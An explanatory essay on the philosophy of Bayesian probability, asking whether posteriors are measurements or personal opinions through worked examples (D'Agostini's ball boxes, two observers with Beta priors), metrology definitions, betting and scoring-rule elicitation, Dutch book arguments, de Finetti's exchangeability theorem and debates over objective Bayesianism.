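# Are Bayesian probabilities measurements or opinions? Personal belief, objective posteriors and convergence to the truth

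## Credences, updating and what counts as a measurement

Bayesian probability is a way of reasoning under uncertainty. It uses a number from 0 to 1 to express how strongly someone believes a proposition, and a fixed rule to update that number as evidence comes in. Some of its core ideas go back to a 1763 paper by Thomas Bayes. Statisticians and physicists now use it to estimate quantities and weigh hypotheses, and philosophers study it as Bayesian epistemology. People compute its results from data, much as a laboratory computes a mass from the readings of a balance, but the computation also needs a starting opinion, which may differ from person to person.

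Suppose two people watch the same ten coin tosses and make no arithmetic mistakes, but one reports a probability of 0.37 that the next toss will land heads and the other reports 0.74. If two thermometers in the same room disagreed that much, we would suspect that one was faulty. Here, neither person has broken a rule. Whether either of them has measured anything depends on what the number is supposed to describe, and the word "probability" covers several different things.

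The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses the word credence for a person's degree of belief, so somebody who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Chances, if they exist, are properties of processes in the world. A lopsided coin might have a 0.65 chance of heads even if nobody had ever thought about it. A frequency is the number of times a result occurs divided by the number of trials, such as 386 heads in 600 tosses. In *Teaching statistics in the physics curriculum*, the physicist D'Agostini (1999) distinguishes past frequencies, which are known data, from future frequencies, which are unknown numbers that people can hold credences about.

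The prior is a person's credence before taking certain data into account, and the posterior is their credence afterwards. The likelihood is the probability of the data if a hypothesis is true. D'Agostini compares likelihoods to the response of an apparatus, because they describe what the instrument would show if the hypothesis were true. Likelihoods are the part of the calculation that looks most like laboratory work, but D'Agostini adds that they usually rest on assumptions too, for instance that errors follow a bell curve.

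### Bayes's theorem in odds form

Bayes's theorem connects these quantities. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(H)}=\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E)},$$

where the bar means "given". Learning $E$ changes the credence in $H$ by the same factor by which supposing $H$ changes the credence in $E$. Now write the same line for a rival hypothesis $K$ and divide one by the other. The term $P(E)$ cancels, and what remains is

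$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(K\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(K)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid K)}.$$

In words, posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

D'Agostini illustrates the rule with six boxes of five balls each. The boxes are numbered 0 to 5 by how many white balls they contain, and the rest of the balls are black. Somebody picks a box at random, then repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. A white ball is four times as probable from box 4 as from box 1, and the reverse holds for black, so each white ball multiplies the odds of box 4 against box 1 by four and each black ball divides them by four. In D'Agostini's simulation the chosen box was box 1. Two white and three black balls in the first five draws left the odds at 1 to 4, with credences of 0.062 in box 4 and 0.246 in box 1. After 50 draws, 41 of them black, the credence in box 1 was above 0.99.

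D'Agostini then changes how the box gets its contents. Somebody fills it with five balls taken blindly from a large bag in which half the balls are black and half are white. Mixed boxes are now more likely than uniform ones. The prior is 1/32 for five white balls and 10/32 for three. Drawing one white ball gives a likelihood ratio of 5/3 for five white balls against three in both versions. The odds on five against three therefore move from 1:1 to 5:3 in the original version and from 1:10 to 1:6 in the altered one, where three white balls is still much more likely.

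Few people would call that difference a matter of opinion, because how the box is filled determines the prior. For most hypotheses, nobody knows of such a procedure.

### Two observers and one coin

QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* gives an example in which nothing in the set-up fixes the prior. Two observers watch the same coin without knowing its chance of heads, $p$. Since $p$ can be any number between 0 and 1, each prior is a curve over that range instead of a list of credences. Both priors are Beta distributions. The height of Beta($a$, $b$) at $p$ is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. Observer 1's prior is Beta(1,8), which is concentrated near 0, and Observer 2's is its mirror image, Beta(8,1).

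Beta curves are popular because updating them takes only addition. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, Beta($a$, $b$) becomes Beta($a+h$, $b+t$), and the forecast probability of heads on the next toss is $(a+h)/(a+b+h+t)$. The prior therefore acts like a stock of imaginary earlier tosses. Observer 1 forecasts as if one head and eight tails had already come up, and observer 2 as if eight heads and one tail had. Someone who started with a flat curve, Beta(1,1), and saw seven tails in a row would also arrive at Beta(1,8), so the formula does not distinguish real tosses from imaginary ones.

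| Tosses | Heads | Observer 1's forecast | Observer 2's forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/9 = 0.11 | 8/9 = 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 6 | 7/19 = 0.37 | 14/19 = 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 600 | 386 | 387/609 = 0.635 | 394/609 = 0.647 | 0.01 |

The row for ten tosses uses a hypothetical result of six heads, and the row for 600 uses a QuantEcon simulation with the chance of heads set at 0.65. The gap between the two observers' forecasts after $n$ tosses is $7/(n+9)$ however the coin lands, because both observers add the same heads and tails to different starting counts. Each forecast is a weighted average of the prior forecast and the observed frequency. The prior's weight is $9/(n+9)$, which is nearly half after ten tosses and about 1.5% after 600.

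The odds form shows something that the table hides. Compare two particular values of the chance, 0.6 and 0.3. Six heads in ten tosses are about 6.8 times as probable if the chance is 0.6, and both observers accept that figure. Observer 1 starts with odds of roughly 1 to 50 for 0.6 against 0.3, going by the heights of the prior curve, and ends with roughly 1 to 7. Observer 2 starts at 128 to 1 and ends near 870 to 1. The two sets of odds differed by a factor of about 6,400 before the tosses and differ by the same factor afterwards. More data will never shrink it, since every toss multiplies both observers' odds by the same number. After the 600 tosses, though, both have odds of more than $10^{62}$ to 1 for 0.6 against 0.3, and a factor of 6,400 no longer affects any forecast of the next toss. (Their forecasts of the whole future sequence are still further apart than the table suggests.)

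Both forecasts approach 0.65 because the frequency of heads does, by the law of large numbers. If the tosses are independent and each has chance $p$ of heads, the frequency in $n$ tosses has mean $p$ and a standard deviation, or typical departure from $p$, of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With $p = 0.65$ that is 0.15 for ten tosses and 0.019 for 600, so QuantEcon's 64.3% of heads is unremarkable. By the strong version of the law, the frequency in an endless sequence of tosses converges to $p$ almost surely. "Almost surely" means with probability 1 under a stated distribution, here the data law, which is the distribution that actually generates the tosses. An endless run of heads is still possible, but its probability under the data law is 0.

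Leaving the distribution unnamed causes mistakes. The event that the frequency tends to exactly 0.65 has probability 1 under the law of a 0.65 coin and probability 0 under the law of a fair one. QuantEcon points out that it also has probability 0 under each observer's predictive distribution, which gives the probabilities of sequences of tosses averaged over $p$ using the observer's prior. This is because a smooth prior gives each single value of $p$ probability 0.

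The law of large numbers does not settle what a probability is, because its premise already includes a probability. If we read $p$ as a chance, the law describes how a fact about the coin shows up in long runs. We can also read $p$ as a credence, in which case the law implies that anyone who has credence 0.65 in heads on each toss, and regards the tosses as independent, must be nearly certain that the frequency in a long run will be close to 0.65. D'Agostini prefers the credence reading, and objects that people who take probabilities from past frequencies rely on a belief that the trials were alike.

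### Four marks of a measurement

Arguments over whether posteriors are "objective" tend to stall over what the word means. In an online discussion, *Bayesianism (Subjective or Objective)*, one participant observes that people use "subjective" and "objective" to mean more subjective or more objective than themselves. "Measurement" is a better word to argue about because metrologists, who study measurement, have had to define it.

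Their international body is the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). In the vocabulary of JCGM (2012), to measure is to obtain by experiment values that one can reasonably attribute to a quantity. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) casts the net wider. It allows the process to be experimental or computational, provided that it yields an estimate of a property's true value, by comparison with a measurement standard, and a statement of the uncertainty. The output of a Bayesian calculation is therefore not out of the running from the start. Four marks, drawn from this literature, can serve as a working definition:

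- The target exists independently of the person who measures it.
- The reading depends on the target.
- Different sound instruments agree.
- Somebody can estimate the error.

The requirements of an independent target and a dependent reading resemble a view of test validity in psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* reports Denny Borsboom's view that a test is valid for an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the outcomes. A target that is independent of the measurer can still be a state of mind, as when an anxiety questionnaire measures the anxiety of the person taking it. The target can also lack a single exact value. Paul Teller, whom the same entry discusses, denies that even the speed of sound in air has one, since the phrase leaves so much about the air unspecified. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees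 gives the right figure whenever the room happens to be at 20 degrees, but it isn't measuring the temperature, because its reading doesn't depend on it.

JCGM (2012) distinguishes repeatability, where the same operator repeats the same procedure with the same equipment, from reproducibility, where the place, the operator and the equipment change. Observer 1's result is perfectly repeatable, since redoing the ten-toss sum gives 0.37 every time. Agreement between instruments is a matter of reproducibility, which fails here because observer 2 gets 0.74.

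We expect only sound instruments to agree, and laboratories find faulty thermometers by calibrating them against a standard. Much of the disagreement among Bayesians is about whether a prior can be unsound in a comparable way, and against what standard. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on measurement warns that a common bias may affect a whole set of measurements, and two people with the same eccentric prior will reach identical posteriors from the same evidence.

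JCGM (2012) defines error as the measured value minus a reference value, so people can know it exactly only when they have a reference. QuantEcon's simulated coin provides one. After 600 tosses, observer 1's forecast is 0.015 too low and observer 2's is 0.003 too low. With an ordinary coin, people have no such reference and have to use uncertainty instead, which is the spread of values they could reasonably attribute to the target. JCGM (2008) considers a result complete only when a statement of uncertainty accompanies it.

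The observers can also report a margin of error, based on the widths of their posterior curves. After ten tosses they would report 0.37 ± 0.11 and 0.74 ± 0.10 for the coin's chance of heads. The gap is more than three times either margin, and a laboratory that received two such reports on one object would suspect that at least one had left out a source of error. After 600 tosses both margins are 0.019, and the gap is within that margin.

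Official measurement practice allows some opinion into results. A typical result includes a probability, for example that an object's mass is 20 ± 1 grams with a probability of 68%. The JCGM (2008) guide allows laboratories to obtain such figures from the observed scatter of repeated readings or from an assumed distribution "based on the degree of belief that an event will occur", and regards both as recognised interpretations of probability. Rossi (2023) notes that measurement scientists have been debating the nature of probability for more than twenty years, and *Disentangling Classical and Bayesian Approaches to Uncertainty Analysis* argues that the guide's later supplements are Bayesian and philosophically inconsistent with the guide itself.

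A posterior might be the margin of error on a measurement of something else, such as the coin's chance of heads. Or the probability might itself be the measured value, in which case we have to ask what quantity was measured.

### What a probability might measure

A probability might measure its holder's state of mind. Observer 1's 0.37 and observer 2's 0.74 would then describe different minds, and would conflict no more than thermometer readings from different rooms. This suits the view that a probability is a personal opinion. But having a credence is not the same as measuring it. D'Agostini writes that a degree of belief at a given instant "is not measurable", and that nothing that happens later can modify it. An outsider can still probe it with bets. Someone who calls an event 50% probable should accept an even bet on either side, and someone who will take only one side does not believe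 the 50%. The outsider might then claim to have measured something that exists independently of the person measuring it. It is harder to see how observer 1, who only updates and reports, would be measuring their own mind.

Of the things a credence might measure, a chance or a long-run frequency looks most like an ordinary physical quantity. If the coin's chance of heads is 0.65, the two forecasts after ten tosses are competing estimates of it, with errors of 0.28 and 0.09. More tosses bring both closer. But many hypotheses have no chance or frequency to measure. Physicists became more confident in general relativity after Arthur Eddington's 1919 expeditions observed the Sun deflecting light, as Einstein had predicted, but they were not estimating how often general relativity is true.

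The number might instead measure how much the evidence supports the hypothesis. Support would then be a relation between propositions that holds whether or not anybody notices it, as the validity of a proof does. If the evidence fixes one correct degree of support, at most one of the two observers is right, and the other has made a mistake despite faultless arithmetic. This interpretation applies to general relativity as easily as to coins. Its weakness is that a prior can be checked only against further arguments about priors, because nobody can set a degree of support in advance, as a programmer can set the bias of a simulated coin.

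Finally, the target might be a truth value. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Bayesian epistemology describes an approach, which it traces to Richard Jeffrey, that treats a credence as an estimate of a number, 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. Error is then easy to define, and for a coin toss the reference value is known as soon as the coin lands. If the eleventh toss is heads, observer 1 is off by 0.63 and observer 2 by 0.26; if it is tails, they are off by 0.37 and 0.74. But someone who knew that the chance of heads was exactly 0.65 would also be off, by 0.35 or 0.65, on every toss. They would forecast 0.65 whether the coin was about to land heads or tails, so the reading would not depend on the target.

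## The view that a probability is a personal opinion

On the subjective view, the forecasts of 0.37 and 0.74 are two people's opinions about the next toss, and there is no further fact about which is the probability of heads. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, developed this view in a 1926 essay, "Truth and Probability". Bruno de Finetti, an Italian actuary, reached it independently at about the same time and gave a classic statement of it in 1937. The American statistician Leonard Savage based a general theory of decision on it in 1954.

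Ramsey was arguing against the economist John Maynard Keynes. According to the textbook chapter *The subjective theory*, Keynes thought that logical relations of probability hold between propositions and that people can in some sense perceive them. Ramsey replied that he could not perceive any. De Finetti wrote in the preface to his *Theory of Probability* (1974) that "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST". Costa (2026) explains in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST"* that de Finetti meant only that nature does not contain probabilities in the way it contains masses and temperatures. Opinions do exist, and a probability expresses one as a number. In a passage reprinted in *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*, de Finetti adds that the uncertainty behind a probability can concern the future, a forgotten past or even a calculation that nobody has bothered to do.

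### How to measure a belief

De Finetti liked to define a quantity by the procedure for measuring it. In another part of the preface, which *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part V)* reprints, he recalls how much Einstein's treatment of simultaneity struck him. The procedure he used for measuring belief was a bet.

Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, illustrate this view with a game that resembles sharing a cake, where one child cuts and the other chooses. John names a price for a ticket that pays $100 if a certain politician wins re-election. Patrick then decides whether John must buy or sell the ticket at that price. Suppose John's credence that the politician will win is 0.25. If he names $10 and has to sell, he expects to lose $15, because he collects $10 and has a 0.25 probability of owing $100. If he names $40 and has to buy, he also expects to lose $15. He is indifferent between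 buying and selling only at $25, so his price divided by the prize gives his credence.

John's price can differ from his credence for reasons unrelated to the election. If he dislikes risk, he might pay no more than $20 for the ticket and want at least $30 to sell it. Large stakes make this worse. D'Agostini points out that someone who is 99.9999% sure of an event may still refuse to risk $999,999 to win $1 if the $999,999 is about all the money they have. With tiny stakes, people may not think about their price at all, because of what Ramsey called a "reluctance to bother with trifles". The game also fails to reveal John's credence if he can guess which side Patrick will take. If he knows that Patrick is keen to back the politician, he can set the price at $40 and expect to profit by selling the ticket.

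Ramsey found a way to measure belief and value together without relying on money. He needed a proposition whose truth matters to a person only because of what they win by it, which he called ethically neutral. Suppose John prefers a holiday to a book. One gamble gives him the holiday if the neutral proposition is true and the book if it is false, and another gamble swaps the prizes. If he doesn't mind which gamble he gets, his credence in the proposition must be 1/2. Ramsey could then use the proposition like a fair coin to build a scale of value. If John values a third prize the same as an even gamble between the holiday and the book, that prize lies halfway between them on the scale. Further gambles divide the scale more finely.

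To find John's credence in some other proposition $H$, Ramsey looks for a prize $C$ that John values exactly as much as a gamble giving $A$ if $H$ is true and $B$ if it is false. Writing $u$ for value on John's scale,

$$\text{credence in } H=\frac{u(C)-u(B)}{u(A)-u(B)}.$$

If $A$ is at 100, $B$ at 0 and $C$ at 25, the credence is 0.25. The method assumes that whether $H$ is true makes no difference to how much John wants the prizes. Bradley's *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* treats the underlying proof as a solution to the problem of measuring partial belief that is in many ways still unsurpassed. Propositions that are neutral in this way may be hard to find, and Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* offers a theorem that doesn't need them.

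Savage also started from preferences between bets. Someone who would rather have $100 if horse A wins than $100 if horse B wins shows that they think A is the likelier winner. One of Savage's seven axioms implies that they should keep this preference if both bets also pay $100 when horse C wins. People sometimes break the axioms. Savage did so himself when he answered a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, and Pawitan and Lee report that he corrected his answer and kept the axioms. Keeping them is reasonable in a theory of how people ought to choose, but violations are a bigger problem when preferences are used to measure people's beliefs, because the method works only on people whose preferences already fit the theory.

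A scoring rule is a way to elicit a belief without a second bettor. Suppose a weather forecaster reports a probability $q$ of rain and pays a penalty of $(1-q)^2$ if it rains and $q^2$ if it doesn't. If the forecaster's credence in rain is 0.7, the penalty they expect is

$$0.7(1-q)^2+0.3q^2=0.21+(q-0.7)^2,$$

which is smallest when they report exactly 0.7.

| Report | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry | Expected squared-error penalty | Expected penalty using plain distance |
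|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The last column shows why the penalty is squared. If it were just the distance between the report and the truth value, a forecaster with credence 0.7 would expect the lowest penalty from claiming certainty. Statisticians call a rule "proper" if nobody can expect to improve their score by misreporting. Even a proper rule is only sure to encourage honest reports if the forecaster cares about the average penalty. Someone competing for a single prize for the week's best score may have a better chance of winning if they exaggerate.

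### What the number describes

When one of these methods works, it can fairly be called a measurement of John's state of mind. A scoring rule should produce roughly the same figure as the betting game, and the gap between John's buying and selling prices gives some idea of the error. But Patrick learns about the election only to the extent that John knows about it.

De Finetti went further and defined a credence as the price itself. On that definition, John's dislike of risk could not make the price a wrong measure of his credence, because the price would be his credence. That is hard to accept, since a timid person does not become less sure of an event when the stakes go up. D'Agostini avoids the problem by treating the bets as virtual and asking what odds the person would consider fair with an unlimited budget, although nobody can observe a virtual bet.

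A probability may not describe the object itself, even when everyone agrees on it. *Role and Meaning of Subjective Probability* (D'Agostini, 2000) returns to the six boxes of five balls. Before any draw, the probability of white is 50%. After we draw a white ball and put it back, the probability that the next ball is white is 73%. Yet no box has 73% white balls. If we kept drawing from the chosen box, the frequency of white would settle near 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. D'Agostini concludes that the 73% describes a state of mind, not a physical property of the box.

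The frequency would be 73% if we chose a new box at random each time, kept only the cases where the first ball was white, and looked at the second ball. Someone who wants physical probabilities can therefore say that 73% is a property of the whole procedure for choosing boxes. They can't say this about the election, because no such procedure produced it.

### The sure-loss argument

Subjectivists require a person's credences to be coherent, which means that they obey the rules of probability. No credence is below 0, and a proposition that must be true has credence 1. If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the best-known defence of these rules to a passing remark of Ramsey's that a cunning bettor could exploit anyone who broke them. A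 Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money overall whatever happens.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives the example of someone who has credence 0.51 that a statement is true and credence 0.51 that it is false. They are willing to pay 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true, and another 51 cents for one that pays $1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay, so they spend $1.02 to receive $1.

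The full argument goes as follows:

1. If your credence in a proposition is $p$, you should consider $p$ dollars a fair price at which to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the proposition is true.
2. The fair price of several tickets together is the sum of their separate fair prices.
3. If your credences break the rules of probability, someone can put together tickets at your fair prices so that you lose for certain.
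4. If your credences obey the rules, nobody can do this with a finite number of tickets.
5. It is irrational to have credences that make a certain loss look fair.

It follows that your credences should obey the rules of probability. Steps 3 and 4 are theorems. To prove step 4, note that at coherent prices every ticket has an expected gain of zero by your credences, so any finite collection of tickets does too. A collection that lost money in every possible case would have a negative expected gain, so no such collection exists.

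The other three steps are open to dispute. Step 1 is doubtful for mathematical statements. Suppose I have not worked out the thousandth digit of pi and give credence 1/10 to its being a 7. De Finetti's preface allows this kind of uncertainty. But the statement is either necessarily true or necessarily false, so I know that ten cents cannot be the right price for the ticket, and anyone who has done the calculation can win money from me. The strictest version of the rules requires credence 1 in every necessary truth, so I would have to be certain of things I have no means of knowing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that step 1 also assumes part of the conclusion. Calling a price fair because its expected gain is zero presupposes that the credences that a proposition is true and that it is false add up to 1.

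*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) calls step 2 the Package Principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. A person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might be willing to spend $2 on either of two bets, but refuse to take both and risk walking home. Replacing dollars with units of value avoids this problem, but it assumes that the value of two bets together is the sum of their separate values.

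The philosopher Alan Hájek objects to step 5. Whoever sells our incoherent bettor both tickets for $1.02 makes two cents, but the bettor could instead sell the tickets at that price and make the two cents. Hájek asks why the possible sure loss should count against incoherence if the possible sure gain doesn't count in its favour. He repairs the argument by letting people accept bets that look better than fair. Someone with coherent credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would then also sell the pair for $1.02, so coherent bettors can make a sure gain too, but only incoherent ones risk a sure loss.

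It is still unclear why a risk of losing money should count against a belief, since people can refuse to bet and most never meet a cunning bettor. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) rejects the strategy of judging credences by the choices they lead to. Many defenders reply that the loss is only a symptom of valuing the same thing in two ways. In the two-ticket example, the bettor values a certain dollar at $1 when it comes as a dollar and at $1.02 when it comes as two tickets. Ramsey complained that such a person's choices would depend on how the options were worded. His 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* treats the rules of probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. This reading is more convincing, but it supports a narrower conclusion. It shows a fault in the combination of a person's credences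 and how they use them to value bets, since a credence might exist without guiding any choice.

Scoring rules lead to a similar conclusion without a bookmaker. Under squared error, reports of 0.51 for a statement and 0.51 for its negation receive a total penalty of 0.5002, whichever is true, while reports of 0.5 and 0.5 receive 0.5000. The incoherent reports are therefore certain to score worse than a coherent pair the person could have given. The argument assumes that this penalty is a good measure of error.

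### What coherence leaves open

By step 4, a bookmaker cannot guarantee a profit from anyone whose credences obey the rules, however strange those credences are. This holds for both observer 1, whose forecast is 0.37, and observer 2, whose forecast is 0.74. A middleman could still buy a $1 ticket on heads from observer 1 for 37 cents, sell one to observer 2 for 74 cents, and keep 37 cents however the coin landed. The observers would be certain to lose money between them, though neither would have individually accepted bets that guarantee a loss. If they shared a bank account, they would have a reason to settle on one number, but coherence would not determine which.

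Coherence can reveal that a person's probabilities contradict one another, but it cannot show that the initial probabilities were right. D'Agostini explains that, for two events $A$ and $B$, a person may choose any two of the probability of $B$, the probability of $A$ given $B$, and the probability of both, and the rules of probability fix the third. Another version of the sure-loss argument, with bets at different times, supports updating by Bayes's theorem. The posterior then follows from the prior and the likelihoods, but the argument does not determine the prior.

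Finite sets of bets also do not establish countable additivity, the rule that the probability of a union of countably many mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. De Finetti declined to require it. Pawitan and Lee think the issue is not serious, and cite a 1999 proof by Williamson that derives the rule for personal probabilities by assuming that only a finite amount of money can change hands.

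### Exchangeability and the unknown chance

If there are no chances in nature, observers 1 and 2 seem to be reasoning about an unknown chance $p$ that does not exist. De Finetti's answer begins with a judgement that many people would make about a coin, that the order of the results does not matter. He called credences exchangeable if they give the same probability to all sequences of the same length with the same number of heads. Observer 1's credences are exchangeable. For example, their probability for heads and then tails is $1/9 \times 8/10 = 8/90$, and for tails and then heads it is $8/9 \times 1/10 = 8/90$. The tosses are not independent for observer 1, because a first head raises the forecast of heads on the second toss from 1/9 to 2/10.

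De Finetti proved that if someone considers an endless sequence of tosses exchangeable, there is exactly one probability distribution $\mu$ over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that

$$P(x_1,\ldots,x_n)=\int_0^1 p^{h}(1-p)^{n-h}\,d\mu(p)$$

for every sequence of results $x_1,\ldots,x_n$ with $h$ heads. The right-hand side is what we would write down for someone who believed that the tosses were independent, that each had the same chance $p$ of heads, and that $\mu$ described their uncertainty about $p$. For observer 1, $\mu$ is the Beta(1,8) prior. So a person who thinks the order irrelevant must reason as if they were estimating an unknown chance, although the theorem assumes no chances at all.

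We can see why by imagining a very long run of $N$ tosses with $K$ heads. Since order does not matter, all arrangements of those heads are equally probable. The first few results are then like balls drawn without replacement from an urn of $N$ balls, $K of them marked "heads". Drawing a few balls from a huge urn barely changes its contents, so the draws are almost independent, each with probability $K/N$ of heads. The observer doesn't know $K/N$, so they average over its possible values. As $N$ grows, their credences about $K/N$ approach the distribution $\mu$.

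The sequence has to be infinite, or at least extendable without limit. If both balls are drawn from an urn containing one white and one black, the two possible orders each have probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable. But two whites are impossible, so $p$ would have to be 0, and two blacks are impossible, so $p$ would also have to be 1.

The theorem gives subjectivists a respectable way to talk about measuring a coin. They can read $p$ as the long-run frequency of heads, which is a fact about future tosses, and $\mu$ as an opinion about that frequency. Observer 1's report of 0.37 ± 0.11 after ten tosses is then an estimate, with a margin of error, of something external to observer 1. Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability*, writes that exchangeability "fills the gap" between frequency and probability, and that seems right for this kind of example.

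The theorem does not turn the prior into a measurement, because it leaves $\mu$ free, and both observers satisfy it with very different priors. Exchangeability is also an opinion, and sometimes a bad one. Suppose a machine produces heads and tails in strict alternation. After 50 heads and 50 tails, an exchangeable observer with a flat prior gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the next result. The observer will never notice the alternation, because the prior treats order as irrelevant.

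*The subjective theory* presents most of de Finetti's ideas sympathetically but criticises his attempt to reduce chance to exchangeability. One worry is that people judge coin tosses exchangeable because they already think the tosses are physically alike and do not influence one another, which looks very much like a belief about chances. A subjectivist can answer that it is a belief about coins and the hands that toss them, and that adding "the same chance each time" adds nothing observable. The theorem is compatible with both positions.

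### Does the view make science arbitrary?

Critics say that if the prior is unconstrained, the conclusions are too. D'Agostini quotes one of them, the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who wanted people with the same information to start from the same prior. If priors are merely opinions, Jaynes wrote, "they are basically arbitrary and undefined".

D'Agostini thinks this confuses "subjective" with "arbitrary". We can't choose our opinions at will. We can imagine a flying horse, but we can't make ourselves believe in one, and we would lose money if we offered bets as though we did. Having to accept either side of a bet gives people a reason to state what they really believe. They must also take account of everything they know, including that other people give different odds. When people share the same education and information, their probabilities often agree, as they do for the six boxes.

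D'Agostini's reply answers the charge that subjectivists can make up their numbers, but it doesn't deal with people who are sincere and wrong. A man who truly believes in flying horses will accept either side of a bet at his own odds. His credence is sincere and coherent, and it may reflect everything he thinks he knows. The reply rules out insincerity and carelessness, but it gives no standard for calling a sincere prior mistaken.

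The philosopher Jan Sprenger gives a different defence in *The Objectivity of Subjective Bayesianism* (2018). He argues that significance testing, the standard alternative, faces the same worries about bias and disagreement, and that a stated prior makes the assumptions easier for others to inspect. D'Agostini likewise thinks that having to state a prior makes researchers take responsibility for it. Anyone who dislikes the prior can use their own and see whether the conclusion changes. Savage could add that, under certain conditions, enough evidence makes the choice of prior unimportant.

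### Spiegelhalter's essay and its critics

The statistician David Spiegelhalter published a widely read defence of the subjective view in *Nature* in December 2024, which also appeared in *Scientific American* as "Probability Probably Doesn't Exist". He writes that we can check a temperature forecast by measuring the temperature, but there is no "probability-ometer" to check a 70% probability of rain, because we only see whether it rains. He also describes asking audiences for the probability that a coin will land heads. They say 50-50, but he sometimes uses a two-headed coin to show that their answer depended on trusting him.

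The essay's main scientific example is a trial of the steroid dexamethasone in more than 6,000 people in hospital with COVID-19. The treatment saved hundreds of thousands of lives. Among patients on ventilators, the analysis gave a probability of 0.0001 for a difference in deaths at least as extreme as the one observed if the drug had no effect. That figure depends partly on judgement, because it assumes that patients' outcomes were independent and that everyone in a group had the same underlying probability of surviving. Spiegelhalter says neither assumption is true, but he still trusts the conclusion because the effect was so strong that more realistic assumptions would hardly change it.

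Spiegelhalter allows more objective probability than the slogan suggests. He sets quantum physics aside, and accepts that it may be reasonable to speak of "the" probability for roulette wheels, large collections of gas molecules and the inheritance of genes. D'Agostini rejects even the gas example. He argues that a formula can give as many decimal places as we like for the probability that a nitrogen molecule's speed lies in a certain range, but our confidence about a real vessel of gas also depends on how much we trust the formula.

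Spiegelhalter also denies that people can put any number they like on their beliefs. Someone who was 99.9% sure of being able to fly off a roof would soon turn out to be a poor judge of probability. Under the squared-error rule, that person's penalty would be 0.998 out of a possible 1. Scoring forecasts against outcomes provides the outside check that coherence lacks, but only after the event, and it works best on a long record. If it rains on about 70% of the days when a forecaster says 70%, we have reason to trust the forecaster. We still cannot calculate the error in any single forecast, because there is no correct probability to subtract from it.

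The statistician Andrew Gelman replied in *Why probability probably doesn't exist* (2025) that Spiegelhalter was right but had no reason to single out probability, because straight lines and real numbers don't exist either. The angles of a triangle drawn on the ground don't add up to exactly 180 degrees, because the Earth is not flat, but geometry is still useful. One of Gelman's readers noticed a difference between the two cases. A triangle on the ground is the same before and after we measure it, while the probability that a baseball team won yesterday's game goes from 0.54 to 1 when we read the result, even though nothing about the game has changed. We would expect this if the probability described the person reading the result.

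Costa objects to Spiegelhalter's closing advice that it is often useful to act as if probability existed. In Costa's view, this makes probability a convenient fiction, whereas for de Finetti it was the logic of coherent belief, which every rational person must follow. The two are partly discussing different things. Spiegelhalter's advice is based on de Finetti's own theorem about exchangeable events and concerns objective chance, which may not exist. Costa is defending the rules for combining opinions, and the claim that these are compulsory is only as strong as the sure-loss argument and related arguments.

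Costa also appeals to Jaynes, who saw probability as a property of a state of knowledge. Jaynes and de Finetti would agree that observers 1 and 2 must each be coherent. But Jaynes held that two rational people with the same information should, at least ideally, assign the same probabilities, while de Finetti's coherence requirement allows them to differ.

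## The view that evidence fixes one correct probability

Suppose observers 1 and 2 know nothing about the coin except the results of the ten tosses. In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) called agreement between people with the same information "the most elementary requirement of consistency". On this view, at least one observer was mistaken before the first toss, because nothing they knew could justify their prior.

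"Objective Bayesian" usually refers to this position, but people also use the label for more modest ones. Bandyopadhyay and Brittan (2010), in *Two Dogmas of Strong Objective Bayesianism*, distinguish four varieties, and other writers divide the field differently. For the question of measurement, these are the claims to keep apart:

- Uniqueness: a body of information permits only one credence in any proposition. Jaynes argued for this, as did the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys.
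- Default priors: scientists should report results using a prior supplied by a formal rule, so that readers can compare them. The statisticians José Bernardo and James Berger developed rules of this kind.
- Chance matching: someone who knows the chance of an event should have a credence equal to it. The philosopher David Lewis called a version of this the Principal Principle.
- Objective updating: only the step from prior to posterior is objective, and the prior may be personal.

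Uniqueness, the view that evidence fixes one correct probability, would give the strongest grounds for calling a posterior a measurement. The posterior would measure evidential support, people with the same evidence who calculated correctly would agree, and the error in anyone's credence would be its distance from the correct one.

With a default prior, the posterior measures something more artificial, namely what the data would imply for someone who began with that prior. Engineers similarly define a metal's hardness by how far a standard point sinks into it under a standard load. Their results are reproducible partly because everyone agreed to use the same point.

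Chance matching gives a credence a physical quantity to match, but a person who already knows the chance is only copying a measurement. Objective updating gives a credence nothing outside the person to match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a defence of objective updating that compares Bayesian reasoning to deductive logic, which tells us what follows from our premises but not which premises to accept.

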